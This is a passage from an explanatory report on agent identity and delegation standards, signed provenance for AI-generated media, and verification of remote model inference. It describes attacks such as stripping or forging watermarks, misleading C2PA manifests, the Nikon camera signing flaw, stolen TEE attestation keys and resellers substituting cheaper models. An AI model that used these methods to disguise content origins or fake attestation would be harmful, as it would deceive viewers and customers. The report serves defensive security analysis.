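When the booking request arrives, the airline checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope, and then applies its own rules. Several internal systems may handle the booking, including those for seats and payments. The airline can exchange Ana's token for a transaction token tied to this purchase and pass that among them instead. An attacker who found the transaction token in a log could not use it to buy something else or change the amount.

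The airline also logs the request. Kasselman and colleagues would require the log entry to include the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and a request identifier. Any tampering with the log must also be detectable. If the booking is wrong, an investigator can find out which agent made it and under whose authority. If Ana's account is closed or the agent comes under suspicion, services can notify one another and stop accepting tokens before they expire.

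If the cheapest flight costs $950, the authorization server can send a notification to Ana's phone asking her to approve the higher price. Clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough, because the airline could not verify that Ana, rather than the agent, had approved it. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for these notifications is better suited to approvals at the start of a task than partway through. Frequent requests are also risky. NIST compares them with an attack in which criminals send a victim login prompts until the victim approves one without reading it.

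### Where agents fit the standards less well

Somebody has to work out which permissions (OAuth scopes) Ana's request for a trip requires. Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their draft, and they leave each company to write its own access rules. This is reasonable for a document about identity, but these decisions determine how much protection Ana gets, because an agent with a verified identity and permission to do everything is not much safer than one with her password.

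The draft also needs work. At the June meeting, according to Stride and Richer, Yaron Sheffer supported taking it on but complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". In particular, it was unclear when a company could rely on WIMSE's standards alone and when it would also need OAuth. Richer asked for the draft to be more specific about which agents look like ordinary workloads and which do not. In comments to NIST, OpenID Foundation (2026) members raised a related concern that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing" in their use and deployment.

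Giving every agent its own credential is also harder than the Wayfare example suggests. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) considers platforms that host many agents for each customer, perhaps one for every chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use, so all of a customer's agents end up sharing one credential, and the services cannot tell them apart.

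Carleton, who works at Anthropic but does not present the draft as a company position, proposes that the platform certify its agents' identities. An administrator configures a service once to trust the platform's signing keys for a given customer. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent with the agent's identifier, name, group and role, and the agent exchanges this statement for an access token. In Carleton's example, the statement expires after five minutes. A new agent can start work without anyone registering it first.

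The drawback is greater reliance on the platform, since anyone who controlled its signing keys could create fake agents that the service would accept. When a company retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, but existing tokens keep working until they expire. The proposal covers agents acting for themselves, so handling Ana's booking would also require a way to delegate her authority. Even so, it addresses a practical obstacle that a general framework can easily leave out. Others are adapting the same standards, including Ni and Liu (2026) in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a separate draft from Huawei.

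### Academic proposals for delegation and agent IDs

Researchers outside the standards groups reached similar conclusions earlier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. Its design uses a user token that identifies the person, an agent token that describes the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and specifies what the agent may do. A service can check all three and trace an action back to the person who authorized it.

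They also consider how to turn instructions in ordinary language into permissions, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave out. A model could translate "book me a trip but don't spend more than $900" into formal access rules for a person to review and conventional software to enforce. The model might mistranslate the request, but Ana could see the mistake before the agent acted, and the software would still enforce the rule if an attacker later manipulated the agent.

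In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. People dealing with the system could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact if it needs to be shut down. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

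An airline using AIMS learns which agent is making a request and what that agent is allowed to do. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the airline might also learn whether the agent had passed a safety test or caused an earlier incident, but it would have to trust whoever supplied that information.

### Tools, websites and payments

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note that MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorization and follows the draft of the next version, OAuth 2.1.

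A protected MCP server rejects requests from an agent without a token and directs the agent to the right authorization server. After the user consents, the agent receives a token meant for that MCP server alone. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not pass the agent's token on to another service. If it needs data from another service, it must get a separate token. Without these rules, a malicious tool could collect tokens and use them at other services.

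MCP makes authorization optional, however, and programs running on the user's machine often take their credentials from local settings instead. An MCP server can also ask the user for extra information during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but NIST points out that someone could use it to ask for a password, which would bring back the problem OAuth was meant to solve.

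Agents also visit many websites that have no prior arrangement with the agent's operator. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a name that the visitor sends, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which many customers of a cloud company may share. Web Bot Auth replaces these with signatures. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs its web requests and says where to find the keys, and the website fetches them and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify the signatures.

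An agent's signature covers only the parts of a request that the agent lists. If these include the website's name, nobody can reuse the signature at another site. If they include little else, someone who captures the request might be able to attach its signature to a different request at the same site until the signature expires, unless the site rejects repeated signatures. A valid signature identifies the agent's operator, such as OpenAI, but doesn't identify the user or show that the user authorized a purchase. Critics object that the system could give companies such as Cloudflare too much power over which agents may use the web.

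Payments need better evidence of what the user agreed to. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorized. If Ana is present when the agent finds a flight, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact purchase and price. If she wants the agent to wait for a cheaper fare while she is asleep, she first signs an intent mandate with her conditions, such as Boston to Lisbon for no more than $900. A payment mandate then shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

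The OAuth token in the earlier example shows that Ana allowed the agent to book flights. A cart mandate would show that she approved this flight at this price, which is much more useful if she later asks her bank for a refund. An intent mandate gives weaker evidence because the agent still chooses the flight. If Ana forgets to exclude overnight layovers, the agent can follow her mandate exactly and still buy a ticket she does not want.

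The current doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves also affect these systems. The example request in Carleton's draft uses a P-256 signature, and Cloudflare's version of Web Bot Auth uses Ed25519. Replacing those schemes should at least be easier for tokens than for released software, because a ten-minute token doesn't have to remain valid for years.

### The NIST agent identity project

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed to build and document working examples of agents that use existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. They limited the first effort to agents inside companies, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

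That choice makes the project easier to manage because a company can register its own agents and control the systems they use. Ana's airline has no such control over Wayfare's agent. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to deal with.

The concept paper also raised questions that the standards do not yet resolve well. One was how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Another was how to handle cases where an agent combines data from several sources into a result that is more sensitive than any of them and that the user may not be allowed to see.

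The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a November conference session. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the responses, and the August blog post also draws on them. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

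The working examples do not exist yet. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".

### What companies already use

The basic standards are much further along than the agent-specific ones:

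| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Widely deployed for conventional software |
| MCP authorization | Part of the protocol, but optional |
| Web Bot Auth | Some companies use it, based on draft standards |
| AP2 | Google has published a specification |
| WIMSE credentials and transaction tokens | Internet drafts |
| AIMS | Working group draft |
| Workload Authorization Grant | One author's exploratory draft |

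Companies can therefore build much of the Wayfare example today, at least for agents and services they control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already publish instructions for workload identity federation, which lets a customer's program use the identity from its own platform to get short-lived access without a stored API key. Kasselman and a co-author cited all three at the June meeting. Products specifically for agents are also appearing. In September, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combined controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

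Large organisations still have much to do before they can verify agents' identities. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies. MCP relies on OAuth, but an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, cited by the blog IAMDevBox, found that only 8.5% used it, while 53% relied on static API keys. These figures are second-hand and may include many hobby projects that companies would never use, but they fit NIST's account of developers choosing whatever gets an agent working fastest. For consumer agents, NIST concludes that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

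## The case for attaching signed provenance to AI outputs

People who favour the established security tools want to sign AI outputs as well as models, so that each file carries evidence of its origin. Signing a model or giving an agent an identity does little to help someone watching a video on a phone. An AI may have made the video, several apps may have handled it since, and the viewer has never dealt with the company behind the model.

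Content Credentials is the main format for attaching signed provenance records to images, video, audio and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the format draws on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to support it.

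### Why sign outputs instead of detecting fakes

An alternative to signed provenance is software that looks for signs that an AI made a file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, estimates that the company's own detectors might be right about 95% of the time on known image and video generators, provided nobody has altered the file to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors have scored below 70% on difficult tests, and deliberate attacks have pushed some detectors below 30%. People also trust accurate detectors more, so the fakes those detectors miss do more damage.

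More realistic fakes do not make a signature check less accurate. Signatures can also protect real photographs. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo can feed it to an image generator, get a near copy, and point to the AI traces in the copy as proof that the original is fake. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy defence against such claims. C2PA therefore supports cameras and newsrooms as well as AI services. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial that the British government began on some of its own material in October 2026.

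### How a C2PA manifest works

C2PA calls each provenance record a manifest, though it contains more than the list of hashes in a signed model. When an AI service generates a video, its software builds the manifest in five steps:

1. Write assertions, which are statements about the file. Under C2PA's guidance, the software records a "created" action with the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia, a standard term for media made by a trained model.
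2. Hash the video and add the hash as another assertion. This ties the manifest to one particular file. The hash skips the space that the manifest will occupy, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change it.
3. Hash every assertion and list those hashes in a claim, along with the name of the software.
4. Sign the claim and attach the signer's certificate. A timestamp authority can add the time.
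5. Store the assertions, claim and signature inside the file.

If someone edits the source type to make the video look camera-made, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also change the hash in the claim, the signature no longer verifies.

Editing the content adds another manifest. In one of C2PA's examples, a newspaper receives a photo from a C2PA-enabled camera, crops it and darkens the edges. The editing program creates and signs a new manifest that lists these edits, identifies the original photo as the parent, and includes a hash of the edited version. The camera's manifest stays in the file as history. A reader can trace the published picture back to the camera, but relies on the newspaper to list its edits honestly.

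Anyone checking a picture needs to confirm three things: the file contains a signed manifest, the signature is valid and comes from a signer on a trusted list, and the hash matches the content. There are separate disputes over who controls that list and what signing reveals about photographers.

### Lost manifests and invisible watermarks

The hash covers exact bytes. Saving a picture at slightly lower quality or converting it to another format rewrites those bytes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hash then stops matching even if the image looks identical. A newspaper's editing program can sign a new manifest after each change, but most social apps do not. Many delete the manifest, and a screenshot is a new file that never had one.

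Invisible watermarks last longer because they are part of the picture or sound. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a decoder recovers the hidden data. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image, and counted it as present if the decoder recovered about 75% of the bits correctly. An image without the watermark should match about half the bits by chance, and the chance of matching at least 192 is far below one in a trillion. The watermark can therefore lose many bits to compression and still be detected.

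Google's SynthID is another invisible watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes combining it with Content Credentials on images, and OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. A watermark is too small to hold a full manifest, but it can hold a reference number that leads back to a lost one:

1. The AI service saves a copy of the manifest in a database and hides its reference number in the image.
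2. A user posts the image, and an app deletes the manifest.
3. A checking tool reads the number from the pixels and fetches the saved copy.
4. The tool compares the hash in that copy with the image.

If the hashes match, the result is as reliable as if the manifest had stayed attached. A screenshot or recompression changes the image's hash, so the watermark then shows only that the image probably derives from the one in the database.

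Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite methods that do so almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Forging a watermark onto a real photo is harder but possible. A public decoder helps attackers because they can keep adjusting an image until the decoder no longer detects the mark. OpenAI offers a public checker anyway, but it detects only signals from OpenAI's own tools, so an image with no detected signal could still have come from another company's model.

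### How often platforms keep and show the credentials

In October 2025 reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed anything, describing the clip as "altered or synthetic content" in a note viewers could see only by opening the description. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

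The Post tested only one clip, but a larger test in the same month also went badly. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools. Indicator's test was more lenient than the Post's, because a platform could pass by reading the credentials at upload and adding a label, even if it then deleted the credentials.

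When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Some of the fault lay with the AI tools. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to output from Meta AI. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work well when the AI company adds credentials and the platform labels the content that carries them. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July, but Meta's record suggests that a seat on the committee does little to guarantee that a company will use the credentials.

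### The Nikon Z6 III

In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains how. Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera, which could overlay a new shot on a stored one. He selected the stored photo, took the new shot with the lens cap on, and got a signed copy of the graphic. A public C2PA checker accepted it.

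Horshack later used the same flaw to get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The camera signed whatever its multiple-exposure mode produced, so he did not need to break any cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Two weeks later it emailed users to say it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The invalidation also hurt honest photographers, because Nikon told them the credentials on their existing photos could no longer serve as proof of provenance. But cameras that already had certificates could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service.

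Revocation also had little effect on what the public saw, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to, his images failed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. It found that, months later, Adobe's tool still showed the signature on one of these images as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal which pictures someone is examining.

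### Which combinations give reliable answers

Young and colleagues tried to work out when a checking tool can be confident in its answer. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs media in its own secure data centre, adds a watermark, and stores a soft hash, which is computed from a picture's general appearance so that lightly edited copies still match. The manifest has three possible results, and the watermark and soft hash have five each, which makes 75 combinations. The team identified 60 that could occur.

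Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, and those 20 came down to two routes:

- The file contains a valid manifest, and its hash matches the content.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the content.

Both routes end in an exact hash match. A watermark or soft hash alone cannot show that the file is the one the company signed. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to investigators.

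That advice would prevent many mistakes, but it would leave many AI-made files without a label. If an app recompresses an AI-generated video, the watermark may still be strong evidence that an AI made it, which is often all a viewer wants to know. The Decoder said it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

Accurate records can also mislead people. Suppose someone takes a real photo of a protest and uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from the sky. The tool correctly records an AI edit and adds a watermark. If a platform then shows only the word "AI", viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They propose showing the original picture and marking where the edit was made.

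An attacker can also strip the manifest and watermark from an AI image and use a key stolen from a device to sign it as a camera photo. The trusted list protects viewers only if someone has noticed the theft and removed the signer from the list. For this reason, Young and colleagues think that an ordinary offline camera or computer cannot provide high confidence and that signing needs to happen in protected hardware.

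Nemecek and colleagues showed that an attacker may not even need a stolen key. They generated 500 images, watermarked them as AI-made, and attached one of two manifests:

| Field | Honest manifest | Misleading manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Action | created | edited |
| Source type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Left out |
| Software | StableDiffusionXL/1.0 | PhotoEditor/2.0 |

C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an AI made the content, so a manifest is valid with or without that disclosure. A manifest that omits it can point to a human editor while the image's watermark points to an AI. One experiment checked both the manifest and the watermark and flagged any conflict, which sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped versions. The experiment used self-made certificates that a public checker would not trust, but a trusted editing program that omitted the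 disclosure would cause the same problem. The method fails if an attacker removes the watermark first.

### Watermarks and signatures for text

C2PA can cover text in formats that hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, but people often share text without a file. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, the manifest isn't copied with it.

A text watermark biases the model's choice of words. In a simple scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time, while watermarked text might use them 70% of the time. A watermarked 200-word passage would then contain 140 favoured words instead of about 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million ordinary passages. A watermarked 20-word message would contain 14 instead of about 10, and about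 one in 17 ordinary messages would score at least that high by chance.

Rewording a text replaces the words its watermark favoured. Young and colleagues note that every text watermarking method is vulnerable to paraphrasing and performs worse on short passages. OpenAI nevertheless announced in October 2026 that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

Another proposal is to sign each response. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, sets out a draft internet standard that works roughly like this:

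1. The AI service hashes the user's prompt and the model's response.
2. It combines the hashes with the model's name, a hash of its weights, the time and a number that it uses only once.
3. It signs this record and sends the signature with the response.
4. The customer's program fetches the service's public key, rebuilds the record and checks the signature. It also rejects any response with a repeated number or, as a recommended limit, one more than five minutes old.

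Signed provenance would mainly help companies that receive AI responses through software. If a reseller altered a response on the way, the signature check would fail. In a dispute, the AI service could not easily deny that it had given a particular answer to a particular prompt. Sharif wrote in March that no production system yet offered such signatures.

The signature would help ordinary readers less. It is sent in the headers of a web response, so it is lost when someone copies the text, and changing even a comma makes it invalid. A user could also ask a model to repeat a false sentence and get a valid signature on the result. Signing the prompt along with the response reveals this, but only to someone who sees the prompt. The service's signature also doesn't prove that the named model produced the response, which is a harder problem.

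The draft has a single author and expires on 2 October 2026. It specifies P-256 signatures, one of the types now in doubt, and leaves quantum-resistant signatures for a later version.

### What missing and valid labels prove

A file may lack a label because the camera did not support one, the AI tool never added one, or an app or attacker removed it. People who run open models on their own computers can also easily leave the label out. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit which found that only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

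Suppose 300 of 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-made. The platform labels a third of those, roughly TikTok's rate in March, and never labels a real video. Of the 900 unlabelled videos, 200 are still AI-made, so a missing label only lowers the chance that a video is AI-made from 30% to 22%. That is little reason to believe the video. If labels become common, people may instead distrust anything without one. Young and colleagues worry about what this would mean for people who film human rights abuses on devices that cannot sign.

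A valid manifest, like any valid signature, does not show that the signer was honest or correct. For example, a camera can produce a validly signed photo of a staged scene.

Some details that a checker displays may not be protected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a C2PA checker displayed the false location without a warning because the phone had left that field out of the hash. They also replaced timestamps without detection. A failed check doesn't prove tampering either, since an unaltered image from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none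 of the remaining ones.

### What the law requires

Several governments now require labels despite these weaknesses. In the table, the date for China comes from Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, and the other dates come from Young and colleagues' account of the law in January 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content | AI services and platforms | Visible labels, plus hidden labels in the file's metadata | September 2025 |
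| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Hidden disclosures, an optional visible label and a public detection tool | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users | January 2027 |
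| California AI Transparency Act | Sites that host AI systems | Do not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option to add provenance data | January 2028 |

Article 50 applies as far as technically feasible, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. A code of practice is meant to show companies how to comply. Otsuka and colleagues date it to December 2025, but Young and colleagues described it as still in development in January 2026.

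California's disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again to the extent feasible. Young and colleagues regard that as an aspiration, since novices can remove visible labels and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. The state's rule for platforms is more promising because it targets the failure the Post found on all eight platforms. But it could cause new mistakes, because platforms may have to show any provenance data in a widely used format, which could include ordinary photo metadata that anyone can edit.

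### What would show whether labelling works

Researchers can easily test whether platforms keep and show labels. They could repeat the Post's and Indicator's tests with output from many AI tools after California's platform rule takes effect in January 2027. They should also upload real photos with trivial AI edits to find out how often labels make genuine pictures look fake. If platforms still miss half of the content from companies that mark it properly, voluntary adoption will no longer explain the failure.

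The effect of labels on people's beliefs is harder to determine. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that people did learn from labels that content was fake. A more realistic experiment would mix labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and real footage in one feed, because labels on some fakes might make the unlabelled ones more believable.

How much labels reduce deliberate deception depends on which tools deceivers use. Investigators could collect fakes from actual frauds and disinformation campaigns, then count how many came from services that mark their output and how many still had a mark when they reached their victims. If few had one by then, labels might still help with casual sharing but would do little to stop fraud. An internal Microsoft analysis, which Young and colleagues summarise, predicted little benefit for some kinds of harm.

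## The case for verifying the computation itself

A company that downloads a model can check the publisher's signature on the files, but a customer who uses a model on someone else's server receives only the text it produces. That text could have come from the advertised model, a compressed copy of it or something much cheaper to run. People who want to verify the computation argue that such customers need separate evidence of what the server ran.

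Some sellers do appear to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is not available. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 model offerings from three services with a fingerprinting program, which sends prepared questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

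But fingerprints are not conclusive. On a hard mathematics test, the two services whose "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model that small should have done far worse, so the program may have misidentified the substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on medical questions still fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

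Honest providers have problems too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider under heavy load might send requests to a different version of a model without telling anyone. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The bug was in the step that picks each word, so a signature on the weights would have stayed valid.

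The three main ways to check a remote computation are to have the hardware report what it is running, to have the provider supply a mathematical proof, and to repeat some of the work and compare the results.

### How a server reports what it has loaded

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. A typical exchange has five steps:

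1. As the protected environment starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The processor joins this hash to a stored value, hashes the two together, and keeps the result as the new stored value. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece of software and the order in which they loaded.
2. The customer's computer sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The protected program creates a key pair. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the new public key.
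4. The customer's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also confirms that the report contains the right challenge, since an old report would not, and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the customer's computer uses the new public key to encrypt its data, or a key that unlocks the data. Only the protected program can decrypt it.

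If the operator changes one line of the serving software, the measurement no longer matches and the customer's computer refuses to send anything.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so protecting the main processor is not enough. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential computing mode, in which the GPU signs its own attestation report and encrypts its traffic with the protected part of the main processor. Intel is working on a more direct connection between the two, called TDX Connect. Spoczynski and Melara designed their system for hashing weights on the GPU with TDX Connect in mind, but in 2025 the system's hardware attestation still depended on TDX Connect becoming available.

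A measurement of the software does not necessarily identify the model, because the weights usually load after the measurement is taken. The approved software has to check the weights itself, for example by verifying the developer's signature and refusing to run weights without a valid one. Attestation therefore works best together with model signing.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of every production software release in a public transparency log and publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks the servers' signed reports and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log.

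The log prevents Apple from quietly sending one user's requests to a special version of the software. The phone would refuse to use a version that was missing from the log, and researchers could find any version that was in it. Apple also designed the software to delete a user's data after replying and left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use.

This is strong evidence about privacy, which Apple built the system to protect, but weaker evidence about the quality of an answer. The phone verifies that the server loaded published software, but a user would still need to know which model that software runs and with what settings. Users also depend heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers.

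### The Weight Custody Manifest

Attestation can also protect a model's owner from the customer. Banks and governments often want to run a model on their own machines, but the developer doesn't want them to copy the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard for this problem, the Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

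The developer ships the encrypted weights with a signed manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements. When the customer's server starts, it requests the decryption key from a key broker. The broker sends a challenge, checks the reports from the processor and, if the manifest requires it, the GPU, and encrypts the key so that only that server's protected program can read it. The server must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the software is supposed to stop serving the model and erase the key.

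OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence instead of a processor's report and a placeholder instead of a real key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the same OPAQUE executive describes giving the program an approved measurement and then a changed one. The broker released the key for the first and refused it for the second. The standard's 91 public tests also pass, but they skip cryptographic checks on the GPU. These results show that the decision rules work, but they don't show that the hardware keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

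Approved software can also be unsafe. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it to take them, and attestation will still correctly show that the approved program is running. Somebody has to review the software before adding its measurement to the list.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on a similar system for the company's own service, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. The company says one of its main reasons for this work is to secure its model weights.

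### Physical attacks on server processors

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the machine, because the attacker has to place a device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Research team | Reported equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and partners | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected data on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory |
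| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of an Intel attestation key on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of protected data and attestation keys on newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory |

The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report stating that approved software is running in a protected area when it is not. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the GPU's guarantees depend partly on the processor it is connected to.

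Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said physical security reduced the risk. These replies are reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings, where the main worry is a remote hacker or a curious administrator. They don't suit the Weight Custody Manifest, whose purpose is to protect weights on a machine that the suspected thief may own.

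Apple planned for some physical attacks. It inspects server components before use. It also routes requests through a relay that hides who sent them, so someone who tampers with one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

### Mathematical proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof avoids relying on the hardware. It can work because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server reports this result, with semicolons separating the rows:

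[1 2; 3 4] × [2 0; 1 3] = [4 6; 10 13]

The last number should be 12. To check the result without redoing the multiplication, the customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5. Multiplying the second matrix by (1, 5) gives (2, 16), and multiplying the first matrix by (2, 16) gives (34, 70). Multiplying the server's answer by (1, 5) gives (34, 75) instead, so the server made a mistake. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes about 300 million. If the customer works with remainders modulo a prime near two billion and draws the random numbers from that range, a wrong answer passes at most about once in two billion tries.

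Proofs for whole models use related mathematics, but they must also work for a customer who does not have the weights. The provider first fixes the weights by publishing a commitment, which is a short value such as the top hash of a Merkle tree. It then proves that y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the committed weights W, the prompt x and the random seed r produced the output y. In a zero-knowledge proof, the customer learns that this statement is true and nothing more about the weights.

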